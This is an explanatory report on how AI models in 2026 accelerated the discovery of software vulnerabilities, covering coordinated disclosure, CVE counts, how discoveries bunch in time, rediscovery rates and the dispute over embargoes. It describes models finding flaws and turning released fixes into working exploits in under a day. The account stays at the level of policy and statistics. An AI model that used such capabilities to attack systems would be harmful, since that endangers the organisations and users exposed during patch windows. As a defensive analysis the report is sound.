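# Mass discovery of software flaws by AI and the risk of many organisations being exposed at once

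## How a software flaw is found, fixed and attacked, and why a burst of flaws could matter

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone break its security, for example by reading private files or taking over the machine. Nearly every large program has some. For decades, finding serious ones was slow work done by a small number of specialists, and many flaws went unnoticed for years. AI systems have made the search much easier. In April 2026 the US company Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to an AI model called Claude Mythos Preview. According to the IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026), the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, even when a non-expert used it.

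Much of the world's software is built from shared parts. If AI finds many serious flaws in those parts within a few months, banks, hospitals and government offices could all be open to attack during the same weeks. Whether a wave of break-ins would follow depends partly on things that have little to do with AI, such as how volunteers handle bug reports and how fast hospitals install updates.

### The life of one flaw

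The following case, including its dates, is invented. An open-source library (code that anyone may read and build into their own programs) opens image files. Its maintainers, the people who look after it and decide what changes go in, are two volunteers. A web browser, a hospital records system, a bank's document-upload page and a brand of security camera all contain the library. It is a dependency of each, meaning software that another program needs to work. The library is "upstream", where people write and fix the code. Every product, organisation and person that relies on it is "downstream", including camera owners who have never heard of it.

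For six years the library has mishandled one rare kind of image, and nobody knows. A carefully built file of that kind could make the program that opens it carry out the sender's instructions. The code stays the same when somebody finds the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center has handled flaw reports since 1988, and its handbook, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), describes discovery as the event that divides everybody into those who know about a flaw and those who don't. Most of the danger described below depends on who learns of the flaw, and when.

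On day 0, a researcher working with an AI model finds the flaw. She writes an exploit, a working method of using a vulnerability to attack a system, but only to prove that the flaw is real. An attacker may already have found it too. The CERT guide warns that "if one person can find a vulnerability, somebody else can, too", and this possibility of rediscovery, two parties finding the same flaw independently, remains at every later step.

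On day 1 she writes privately to the maintainers. This is the first step in coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker in private and publishes only after a fix or a deadline. The period of secrecy is called the embargo. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*, written for maintainers by one of its working groups, lists the customary lengths. A mailing list for operating-system distributors prefers under 7 days and allows 14 at most, the CERT Coordination Center publishes after 45 days with few exceptions, and Google's deadline is 90 days. Deadlines exist because many suppliers left their users exposed when they had none. The embargo is also risky, since attackers may find the flaw or learn of it through a leak while users don't know they need protection.

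The maintainers reply within a day or two and then have to work out whether the report is true. It may describe an ordinary bug rather than a security flaw, or behaviour that they intended. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which supports Kubernetes and other open-source projects, estimates that judging one report takes hours to days. On day 9 the volunteers confirm the flaw and start on a fix. They work in private because an attacker who saw them testing the fix could work out what the flaw is. Fewer people review the fix as a result, so it may miss part of the problem or break something else. Some products still use an old version of the library that the new code doesn't fit, so somebody has to write a backport, a version of the fix for that older software.

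The maintainers also request a CVE, an entry with its own number in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. The browser maker, the bank and the camera company can tell from the number that they are all talking about the same flaw, but not how urgent it is.

Because large companies depend on the library, the maintainers warn a few of them on day 50, under embargo, so they can test the fix and prepare. OpenSSF suggests between 1 and 30 working days for this. Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

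On day 60 the maintainers release the fixed version and announce the flaw. Anyone can then compare the old code with the new, and the difference points to the weak spot. OpenSSF's guide says that attackers can usually work out an attack from the change, even if they have only the finished program and not its source code, and that holding back the details delays them by a few days at most. AI shortens this step too. The European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, reported in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that current models can go from a released fix to a usable attack in well under a day. This speed makes release day risky, because protection becomes available just as the largest number of attackers learn what to attack.

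The fix now has to reach the affected systems. The bank runs its own upload page and repairs it on day 64. The browser maker releases an update on day 62, and most copies install it automatically. The hospital's supplier needs until day 95 to test a new version, and the hospital installs it on day 120, by which time its system has had a publicly known flaw for 60 days. The camera company has closed, so its cameras will not be fixed. The CERT guide distinguishes a product from an instance of it, as one might distinguish a model of car from a particular car. Coordinated disclosure gets the product fixed, but somebody must still repair each instance, except those whose settings already keep the faulty code out of reach.

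If criminals had used the flaw on day 30, it would have been a zero-day, which here means a vulnerability attacked before a fix is publicly available. Other writers use the word differently, which causes confusion. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an IMF paper (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), counts attacks on or before the day of disclosure as zero-days in its chart of how quickly attacks begin. ESRB applies the word to any previously unknown flaw, attacked or not. This last meaning is usually the one intended in headlines about an AI model finding thousands of zero-days, so they are not reports of thousands of attacks.

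A flaw becomes a known exploited vulnerability (KEV) once there is good evidence of real attacks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps one list of KEVs and the firm VulnCheck keeps another. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for its list: a CVE number, reliable evidence of active exploitation, and a clear remedy such as an update. Failed attempts count, even those against a decoy machine set up by researchers to attract attackers. Scanning the internet for vulnerable systems and publishing a demonstration exploit do not count. An entry therefore shows that someone tried to exploit the flaw in a real attack, but not how many victims there were, if any.

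Installing the fix closes the hole but does not remove an intruder who has already come through it. A CISA order of June 2026 requires US agencies that patch the most serious flaws to also check whether attackers got in first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*.

### The argument in five premises

All of that was true before AI. The worry that spread in 2026 is about many such flaws at once, and Adrian and colleagues say plainly that they fear the scale of attacks across common technologies more than any new kind of attack. ESRB's report contains nearly the whole argument, for the financial sector. Stated generally, it has five premises:

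1. AI systems find many serious flaws in widely shared software.
2. The finds bunch together in time.
3. Shared components make the resulting exposure common to many organisations.
4. People write and install the fixes too slowly.
5. Attackers use the interval widely enough for break-ins to strike many sectors together.

Any one of these can be false while the other four are true. AI might find thousands of flaws that hardly anyone could use. CNCF complains of reports about "vulnerabilities" that work only for someone who already controls the machine. Flaws might be found in a rush but still become public at a manageable pace, because a finding has to get through human review and coordination before it becomes a CVE. Ben Edwards of the security company Empirical Security made this point at a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), which runs the catalogue. Exposure might be less common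 than the shared code suggests, because many products contain a faulty component but never use the faulty part.

Repair might speed up along with discovery. Chris Nims of the US bank Capital One told the same forum that about 80% of the AI-written fixes under discussion had needed no human changes, though people still reviewed them. Attackers might also ignore most of the new flaws. Ray Carney of the security firm Tenable said the gap was widening between the number of vulnerabilities disclosed and the smaller number that attackers develop attacks for.

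The conclusion needs all five premises, so modest doubts about each add up. For illustration, someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would give the whole argument about a 33% chance. ESRB gives no probabilities for its scenarios and acknowledges that data on how these models perform in real use are limited.

Even if organisations shared no components, AI-assisted attackers could still break into a great many of them separately. The ESRB makes a related distinction, calling the risk "systematic" when attackers hit multiple institutions independently and "systemic" when the combined damage impairs the financial system itself.

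Correlated exposure means that many organisations are open to attack at the same time for a shared reason. The invented library produces it on day 60, when the hospital, the bank and the camera owners all have the same publicly known hole. Correlated compromise means that attackers have actually broken into many organisations at about the same time for a shared reason. Several things can stop exposure from becoming compromise. The hospital's system may open only images from its own scanners, so an outsider has no way to send it the dangerous file. The bank may have isolated its upload page, so a break-in there doesn't give access to its other systems. Attackers also have limited time and prefer some victims to others. Automation loosens the time limit, and the ESRB fears autonomous attacks on many institutions at once, but the existence of the hole does not determine how many attackers will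 use it.

One flaw in a popular library is enough to cause correlated exposure, and the main effect of a burst is that many flaws compete for the same people's time. Two volunteers who took 60 days over one report may now have forty reports, and the hospital's technicians have many updates to test. Repair capacity is the number of vulnerabilities that a project or organisation can assess and fix in a given time, and any beyond that number become a backlog of known, unfixed flaws. CNCF divides the work into scanning, assessment, fixing and installation. It reported that projects were already stuck at assessment, while Kubernetes, which has better-developed procedures, was starting to get stuck at fixing. Periods of exposure that used to come one at a time then overlap. Hurrying is also risky, because a badly tested fix can take down the system it was supposed to protect.

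A good reply to this argument is that the flaws were there anyway, and attackers lose each one that defenders find and fix. The people who issue the warnings mostly accept this. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, written for Google Cloud, deSouza (2026) expects software eventually to be harder to attack than ever, and places the danger in the "critical window of risk" before then. ESRB also thinks defenders will probably gain more in the long run. On this view, the five premises describe a transition, and the risk depends largely on how long it lasts.

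### The warnings, and the dispute over what to call it

Official warnings multiplied after April 2026. On 1 May Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates across all the technology they use. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports the reasoning that decades of insecure and outdated code have left many hidden flaws, and that AI could expose in a short time what would once have taken years to find. Computer Weekly's *UK’s NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’* sets out the fairly ordinary advice that organisations should start with systems that face the internet, turn on automatic updates where suppliers offer them, and replace equipment that no longer receives fixes.

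The IMF then warned on 7 May that AI makes attackers more likely to find and target weaknesses in widely used systems simultaneously. It said that restricted access to the strongest models and the relative obscurity of specialised financial software were limiting the danger at the time, but it expected both protections to erode quickly. In June CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities promptly and defer lower-risk ones, in effect officially admitting that agencies cannot treat every flaw as urgent.

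*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) counted at least 25 attempts by journalists and analysts to name the surge in disclosed flaws, among them "patchmageddon" and "vulnpocalypse". The number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities had passed 100,000 by mid-November that year. In a talk at the July forum, "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled", Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued that the CVE catalogue exists to give flaws names, so a longer catalogue partly reflects better finding and record-keeping. He also argued that panic pushes managers and suppliers into unproductive responses.

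In August, Lindsey Cerkovnik, then branch chief for vulnerability response at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, told the Black Hat security conference about a presenter who considered the term inaccurate and wanted to "kill the word 'vulnpocalypse'". Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that she understood the objection, because people find it harder to act on a serious threat when its name is unserious and makes it sound unsolvable. She did not dispute the volume of flaws, and recalled heads of product security teams describing themselves as inundated. She worried that organisations would try to treat every vulnerability alike and miss the dangerous ones. She said security chiefs should think about how to persuade their bosses that never patching some flaws is an option.

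## How many flaws AI systems are finding, and what the counts measure

The argument begins with the claim that AI systems find many serious flaws in widely shared software. The evidence that they find many flaws is very strong. It is harder to establish that the flaws are serious, because most of the evidence is CVE counts, and a CVE entry can describe anything from a flaw that lets an attacker take control of a bank's server to a bug that may not be a security problem.

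### How an AI scan works

An AI scan combines a language model with ordinary software, often called a harness, that gives the model code to read and a sealed-off computer for running tests. In the invented image library, the harness would start with code that handles data from strangers, such as the routine that opens image files. The model reads the routine and might form the hypothesis that it uses the size stated in a file without checking it, and would go wrong if that size were false. To test this, the model makes a file with a false size and opens it with a copy of the library. If nothing unusual happens, the model revises or drops the hypothesis.

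A crash counts as a finding only after further checks, because some crashes have no effect on security, some happen only under conditions that never occur in real use, and several may come from the same mistake. The harness therefore repeats the test and merges duplicates, and a second model may try to show that the supposed flaw is a false alarm. Whatever remains becomes a report, ideally one that a person checks before it reaches the maintainers.

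Older tools automate parts of this. A fuzzer feeds a program enormous numbers of damaged inputs and checks for crashes, without any information about the code's purpose. Other scanners search for patterns that have caused trouble before. A language model can also compare what code does with what its programmers apparently meant it to do. The Next Web described a case in which a model found a logic error that no traditional scanner had flagged. The approaches work well together. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, built its harness on top of its existing fuzzing system. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports that the combination found 271 bugs that Mozilla fixed for a single release.

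One model can search thousands of projects for flaws because little in the method is specific to any of them. In April, deSouza observed that general-purpose models are very good at finding flaws even though nobody built them for the task. A human specialist has to learn each unfamiliar program and can study only one at a time, while someone with a model and a harness can run as many copies as they can pay for, each on a different project. Anyone may download open-source code without asking its maintainers. Each program still needs a working test setup, which the model can often prepare, and people still have to check the results.

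### The counts for 2026

VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by the afternoon of 13 November. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, compares this with the tracking site CVE.ICU, which had counted 97,664 by the next morning and gives 48,150 for the whole of 2025. The two counts for 2026 differ by a few per cent, but both were already more than double CVE.ICU's total for 2025.

The monthly figures in the table show when the rise happened. They come from *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from the CVE Program's records. "High or critical" means a score of at least 7 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw by factors such as how difficult an attack would be and what access the attacker would need beforehand.

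| Month | CVEs published | High or critical | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, monthly average | 3,983 | 1,634 | 41% |
| January 2026 | 4,275 | 2,035 | 48% |
| April 2026 | 5,649 | 2,561 | 45% |
| June 2026 | 7,815 | 4,125 | 53% |
| August 2026 | 12,252 | 7,045 | 58% |
| October 2026 | 17,001 | 8,492 | 50% |
| November 2026 | 17,223 | 7,995 | 46% |

From January to November the total comes to about 106,000, which is more than forecasters expected. In February the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association of security teams, predicted close to 60,000 for the year. By June it had raised its main estimate only to about 66,000, and on Epoch AI's figures the year passed that number in September. At the end of September, an article in The Record (Greig, 2026, *Google*) reported a later projection of 96,000, and the total passed that about six weeks later.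 Computer Weekly reported that FIRST's February forecast also gave a 10% chance of more than 118,000, and the year will pass that number too if the pace stays close to November's.

Microsoft issues most of its security fixes in one monthly release, and these releases grew even more steeply. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), written for Cisco's security research group Talos, gives an average of about 100 advisories a month before June, then 975 in September and 1,415 in October. In July, Microsoft vice president Pavan Davuluri told Windows users to expect more fixes in each release because AI was helping to find more flaws, faster and across more code (quoted in Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches a Record 570 Security Flaws*).

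Published totals for that July release differ. Krebs counted "at least 570", while Fadilpašić (2026), in *Microsoft just released its biggest Patch Tuesday ever*, gave 622, most likely because they included different sets of fixes. 新浪网's *微软7月补丁创纪录！单月修复622个漏洞* (2026) describes 622 as the total across all of Microsoft's product lines, with 416 fixes for Windows and 82 for Office. People who count these releases often leave out fixes that Microsoft shipped earlier in the month, for example to its Edge browser or cloud services, and this could explain the difference of 52. That difference is small compared with a rise from 100 to 1,415, but it is a reason not to combine figures from different sources into one series. Both totals are far above the previous record, which Harper (2026), in *AI Helps Microsoft Smash Patch Tuesday Record With 570 Security Fixes*, puts at 206.

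### What a CVE count leaves out, and what inflates it

Several hundred organisations, mostly software makers and security groups, can issue CVE numbers, and they don't agree on what deserves one. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, take the broadest view. They assign numbers to bug fixes because "any bug could be a security bug". Jericho (2026) points out that this policy knowingly includes bugs that are not vulnerabilities. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer who posts as gregkh, counted 2,308 entries for Linux in the first half of 2026 and 843 for Microsoft. He hoped other suppliers would start reporting all their flaws, "not just the ones that they feel like submitting". Linux's larger number is therefore poor evidence that it is less secure than Windows.

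CVE entries and flaws don't match one to one. Two organisations sometimes number the same flaw separately until somebody notices and withdraws the duplicate. Mozilla has long grouped many memory bugs found by its own developers under a single number. Some flaws get no number. A cloud provider that finds a flaw in its own service can fix it for every customer at once, and Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that such providers often do so without requesting a CVE. Small programs that people generate with AI assistants for their own use rarely appear in the catalogue, even when they have serious flaws.

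Record-keeping accounts for part of the growth. Help Net Security notes that VulnCheck and GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, have added entries for old flaws that nobody had catalogued. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that issuing organisations have been clearing backlogs of unpublished entries, and that security researchers are giving many open-source projects sustained attention for the first time. According to Dontje, much of the new volume comes from old code, including established libraries that many products depend on. The count for this code rises because people are searching harder, and the code may be no worse than it was last year.

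A CVE can also be published long after the flaw was found. By late July Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for scanning important software, but only 126 had become published CVEs, according to Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*. Monthly totals depend on how many people are available to check and publish findings, and Help Net Security says a dip often means people were on holiday or ill. November's near-standstill could therefore mean that researchers were finding fewer flaws, or that the people who process them had reached their limit.

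### How much of the rise is due to AI

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register, in a remark quoted by Cornelißen, that AI-assisted searching was behind "a majority of what we're seeing". But VulnCheck's report on the first half of 2026 attributed only 1,061 flaws to AI, about 3% of the CVEs in Epoch AI's table for those months. By 9 November, the firm had credited Anthropic with 442 flaws, roughly 0.5% of the year's CVEs to that point.

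Both statements can be true, because CVE records have no standard place to say that AI found a flaw. Researchers have to infer it from credits and announcements, many of which are vague, so the 3% is best read as a minimum. For example, when Microsoft credited several critical flaws in its May release to an internal team called WARP, the security company Rapid7 (2026) could only speculate that the team knew a great deal about AI-powered research.

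Bressers's "majority" is plausible, though nobody has measured it. At the 2025 rate, about 44,000 CVEs would have appeared in the first eleven months of 2026. The actual figure was 62,000 higher, and this excess made up nearly three fifths of the total. But CVEs were already increasing before these models arrived, by about 20% between 2024 and 2025, and another year of such growth would shrink the excess to half of the total. Record-keeping would account for some of that half, but AI presumably also helped to find some of the flaws that people would have found anyway. The timing makes AI hard to dismiss as the main cause of the increase, because monthly publications tripled between April and November, and gradual growth in the amount of software cannot explain such a jump.

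### How many of the flaws are serious

Epoch AI's table contains about 53,500 entries with high or critical CVSS scores for January to November, against 19,600 in all of 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports a much smaller number, using the company's own risk ratings. Kelli Vanderlee, one of Google's analysts, told The Record that they call a flaw high-risk if an attack would directly and noticeably harm the target's security and the attacker would face no major obstacle. They also expect attacks on such a flaw to work reliably and, typically, on a wide scale.

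The group counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that high-risk flaws rose from 131 to 350 over the same period but still made up only about 3% of August's total. Epoch AI lists 7,045 high or critical entries for August, twenty times as many, mainly because the definitions differ. Google's measure deserves more weight in estimating how many flaws could cause widespread trouble, because it takes account of obstacles and scale.

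Even so, the count rose 2.7-fold, from 131 to 350, while total disclosures in Google's data roughly doubled. Part of the larger rise may be due to timing. Google attributed it to a wider range of affected suppliers and to suppliers' release schedules, which can put many high-risk flaws into one month. Google also said that a handful of suppliers accounted for many of the year's disclosures, including the database company Oracle and Totolink, which makes home routers that few banks or hospitals depend on.

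Google also compared flaws that AI had probably found with the rest. Half of the AI-found flaws allowed remote code execution, which lets an attacker run their own instructions on a machine from elsewhere, compared with 26% of the others. Markovic reports that 58% of the AI-found flaws were medium-risk and 39% low-risk, against 28% and 69% of the others. That leaves about 3% of each group for everything else, including high-risk flaws, so on these figures high-risk flaws are no more common among AI's finds than among the rest. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports that Google thinks the larger share of medium-risk flaws largely reflects researchers' choice of targets, since they point AI agents at critical systems instead of scanning everything.

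Flaws with lower ratings may also be a concern. Microsoft labels each flaw by how likely it thinks attackers are to develop a reliable attack. Satnam Narang of Tenable told Krebs that Microsoft assumes human attackers when it assigns these labels. He cited a test in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview produced demonstration exploits for 13 of 14 known flaws that Microsoft had labelled less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Fourteen flaws are a small sample, and criminals would need to do more work to turn a demonstration into a working campaign. But if the result holds more generally, existing ratings understate the danger of some flaws.

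The premise also requires the flaws to be in widely shared software. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, covers organisations whose products are very widely used, such as Microsoft, Google, Apple, Linux and OpenSSL. Together they disclosed about 1,300 high or critical flaws in June, roughly 3.5 times their highest monthly total before Mythos. That was a little under a third of all such flaws published that month. The remaining two thirds may also include flaws in widely used software, because Epoch AI includes an organisation only if it runs an active CVE programme and has published at least 50 entries since 2020. These criteria would exclude a library with two volunteer maintainers, even if half the world's browsers contained it.

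Premise 1 therefore holds for serious flaws, though there are far fewer of them than the headline totals suggest. The number disclosed each month roughly tripled between January and August under both Google's strict definition and the looser CVSS one, and the increase included flaws in some of the world's most widely used software. Under the strict definition, that meant a few hundred serious flaws a month, out of more than ten thousand flaws in total. AI probably accounts for much of the increase, mainly because it finds more flaws of every kind.

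## Why discoveries and disclosures bunch together in time

The second premise is that the flaws AI finds bunch together in time. Even a large number of flaws could arrive steadily instead. Suppose a project can assess and fix ten reports a month. It can keep up with 120 reports spread evenly over a year. But if sixty of them arrive in one week, clearing those sixty takes six months even if nothing else comes in, and some users stay exposed for all of that time.

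The monthly CVE totals only partly support the idea that discoveries and disclosures bunch together. They climbed from April to November without spiking and falling back, which is consistent with a lasting rise in the rate of discovery. Bunching is easier to see in single projects and on single days. It also matters whether the discoveries or the disclosures bunch. A hundred flaws found on one day do little harm if the finder reports them at a pace the maintainers can manage and nobody else finds them in the meantime. Much of the 2026 dispute over disclosure was about whether anyone can still rely on others not finding the same flaws in that time.

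### What produces a burst

The most obvious cause is the release of a new model. Old code contains flaws that earlier tools missed, and when a better model comes out, thousands of people can start looking for them in the same week. Willy Tarreau, who helps to handle security reports for the Linux kernel, described a rise in reports to the kernel's security list in a comment that Willison (2026) republished on 3 April. The list used to receive two or three reports a week, but by early 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day, most of them correct. Mythos Preview did not start this rise, which began before Anthropic released that model.

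Other projects had the same experience at about the same time. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations, wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that it was receiving about twice as many security reports as in 2025. In his informal poll of other developers, people from more than two dozen projects, including Firefox and Python, confirmed the trend, though overloaded maintainers were probably the most likely to answer. Later in the year, GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, helped uncover more than 1,000 critical flaws in major open-source projects, according to TechSpot (2026). The number of CVEs per Linux kernel release reached nearly 2,000, after years at around 500. A series of strong models released a few months apart would produce roughly the climb in the monthly totals.

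One flaw can also lead people to others like it, because programmers repeat patterns and a fix may close only one of the places where a mistake occurs. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026) recounts that when a Linux flaw nicknamed Copy Fail became public in spring 2026, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim realised that the fixes were insufficient and shared another fix the same day. Two related Linux flaws, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia, also became public that spring. *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend* reports Kroah-Hartman's view that the recent flaws were very minor, and that the real novelty was a fashion for naming bugs and publishing exploits for them. His later figures for the kernel, which TechSpot reported, show a steep rise, but he may be right that publicity made this cluster look worse.

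Deadlines can bunch publication too. If someone reports a thousand flaws on one day and gives every maintainer 90 days, all thousand deadlines expire together. Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm, Detailed* (2026) predicted a surge of this kind. Sonatype, which sells tools for managing open-source components, dated Anthropic's first Mythos Preview reports to 7 April. It expected compulsory disclosures to begin on 7 July and end in early September, by which time the number of public AI-found CVEs would have risen from about 60 to more than 3,000. (Ninety days plus the possible extension of 45 actually ends on 20 August.)

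Anthropic's findings did not produce that surge. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that just under a tenth of the findings had reached a maintainer after nearly five months. A maintainer's 90-day deadline cannot start before the report arrives, and people had to check most findings before Anthropic sent them, so the deadlines spread out. The unsent reports explain the shortfall at least as well as exaggeration does, although Sonatype had written that a shortfall would mean Anthropic had exaggerated its finds.

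Large suppliers bunch publication on purpose. Microsoft, for example, publishes flaws found on many different days together in one monthly release. This gives customers a date they can plan for, but it also gives attackers a large batch to study. Among the spring releases listed in Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Oracle fixed at least 450 flaws, and Google fixed 127 in its Chrome browser, up from 30. When discovery speeds up, fixed release dates produce larger spikes in disclosure, though they don't add to the total number of flaws.

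When a flaw leaks, nobody gets to choose the disclosure date. Kim had followed the usual Linux procedure of fixing the code in public without comment and explaining the fix's importance only to a closed group of security engineers. Somebody else noticed the change, worked out what it meant and published it. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes an embargo, possibly Kim's, that ended within hours because outsiders had independently found and published the same class of flaw. No Linux distribution had a fix ready.

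Embargoes on flaws in widely shared software are especially likely to fail, because more suppliers need advance warning. If, for example, each party had an independent 2% chance of leaking the flaw, an embargo with two parties would fail about 4% of the time, and one with twenty parties about 33%. Jericho (2026), in *vulnerability embargos are dead*, points out that a single open-source project can break an embargo by saving a fix where anyone can read it.

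### How often two parties find the same flaw

Even an embargo that nobody breaks protects users only until attackers find the flaw themselves. The rediscovery rate is the share of flaws known to one party that another finds independently within a given time. Estimates of this rate in two 2017 studies differed widely.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, studied 207 vulnerabilities and their exploits. The data covered 2002 to 2016 and came from a private research group, which they treated as a stand-in for a government's hackers. They divided the years into equal intervals. At the end of each interval, they counted the group's secret flaws that other people had found and made public, removed those, and carried the rest forward along with any new ones. The rediscovery rate is the median share removed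 per interval.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) instead uses software makers' records. It covers 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in Chrome, Firefox, the Android phone system and the OpenSSL encryption library. Its rediscovery rate is the share of these flaws that at least two separate parties reported. If one flaw in ten has a second report, the rate is 10%, and further reports of that same flaw don't change it.

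| Collection | Flaws | Found again within about 90 days | Found again within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's private group | 207 | 0.87% | 5.7% |
| Chrome | 1,798 | 9.5% | 10.2% |
| Android | 352 | 20.2% | 21.9% |

Herr and colleagues found a rate of 12.7% across all four programs, with Firefox at 14.0% and OpenSSL at 3.5%. The gap between the studies is widest over short periods, which matter most for an embargo. At 90 days, the Chrome rate is about 11 times RAND's and the Android rate is about 23 times RAND's.

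Much of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. RAND's group was looking for flaws it could use in attacks, and these may be harder to find than the mix of flaws people report to Google or Mozilla. Some evidence suggests that severity matters. Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes for finding flaws, told Herr and colleagues that its most severe flaws had duplicates 16.9% of the time, compared with 28.1% for the next most severe.

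Ablon and Bogart also counted a rediscovery only if the flaw became public. A flaw that a foreign intelligence service had found and kept secret would not have raised their rate. Ablon acknowledged that comparing several private collections would have been better. The security writer Hanno Böck objected that nobody can know what share of the flaws outsiders have found without seeing every outsider's secret finds. Their 5.7% rate is therefore better read as a minimum.

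Herr and colleagues probably undercount as well. People seldom report a flaw once a fix is out, so later rediscoveries go unrecorded, as do those by criminals. Even reported rediscoveries can be missing from the records. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it within days of each other in 2014, yet OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher. Some errors make the estimates too high instead, because one researcher's success can lead others to search the same part of a program, and their finds are then not fully independent. For flaws that people report to maintainers, the higher estimates are still the better guide, because they come from flaws of that kind and from a sample thirteen times as large.

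Both studies predate today's AI models, and maintainers' accounts from 2026 suggest that overlap has grown. Tarreau wrote that the kernel list now receives duplicates daily, which had "never happened before". Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May of "enormous duplication" by people using the same tools, as Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* reports. The kernel's security team says that several researchers often find the same bug with AI on the same day. Stenberg has also seen detailed duplicate reports at curl.

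Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and two people each find 100 of them. If the two searches are unrelated, about 10 flaws will appear on both lists. If both people run the same model with similar instructions, they will tend to find the same easy flaws, and the lists might share 60 or 80. A flaw that a small free model can find on a laptop is more likely to be found twice than one that takes an expensive search with a restricted model.

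None of these accounts gives a percentage to compare with the 2017 figures. Some of the duplication comes from how people report flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing* points out that people reporting to a private list can't see what others have already sent, so they keep submitting bugs that maintainers fixed weeks earlier. Anthropic's public ledger suggests much less overlap. Garrity found that only 2 of its 2,736 entries were labelled duplicates, although maintainers had patched another 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. Those numbers probably understate the overlap, because Anthropic looks for existing fixes before it reports a flaw and most of the entries were still unfixed.

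The more often flaws are rediscovered, the riskier it is to keep them secret and the more useful it is to fix them. People used to debate this mainly in relation to government hackers. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* observes that US officials, who must choose between disclosing a flaw and keeping it for spying, would rarely disclose if rediscovery were rare enough. The same trade-off applies to flaws that AI finds. Suppose defenders find 1,000 flaws and attackers already know 1% of them. Fixing them all takes 10 away from attackers, but the published fixes reveal another 990 that attackers can use against anyone slow to update. If attackers already know 30%, the fixes take away 300 and reveal 700, and each month of delay leaves attackers able to use those 300 for another month.

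Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Duplicate reports show that well-meaning researchers find some of the same flaws. Criminals can buy or download many of the same tools, but they don't file reports, so how many of those flaws they also find is a guess.

### The dispute over 90 days and embargoes

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a convention under which whoever finds a flaw publishes it after 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix if one arrives sooner. The 90 days give maintainers time to write the fix, and the 45 days give users time to install it. Waiting 90 days is fairly safe on RAND's estimate, because outsiders publicly disclose fewer than one in a hundred secret flaws in that time. The share is one in ten or one in five on the Chrome and Android figures, and similar AI models may have raised it further.

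In April, Stanley (2026), a maintainer who coordinates security reports for several large projects, questioned whether embargoes still had a purpose. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, he told other developers that he was tempted to assume that anyone could easily find a flaw that a language model had found, and to stop handling such flaws in secret. By May, maintainers of the Linux kernel and of three programs that look up internet addresses seemed to agree, as Coopersmith (2026) noted in the same discussion. The kernel's new rule, reproduced in *Linux Kernel Adds Documentation What Qualifies as Security Bug, Responsible AI*, says that anyone who used AI to find a bug must treat it as public, but should still withhold the working demonstration of the bug and offer it to the maintainers privately.

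Other developers objected. One, posting as ROI AI and quoted by Bachmeyer (2026), called publication absurd because it adds time pressure and helps attackers, while private reports let a team work at its own pace. Holt (2026) pointed out that a model's ability to find a flaw doesn't mean anybody is looking, since people scan small projects much less often than large, popular ones. He didn't expect a 90-day embargo, but he wanted a few days, because even an AI-written fix needs testing before release. Stanley agreed and said he had been thinking of large projects. The two positions are therefore compatible, since an embargo on an AI-found flaw may still protect users of an obscure library even if it may do very little for users of the Linux kernel.

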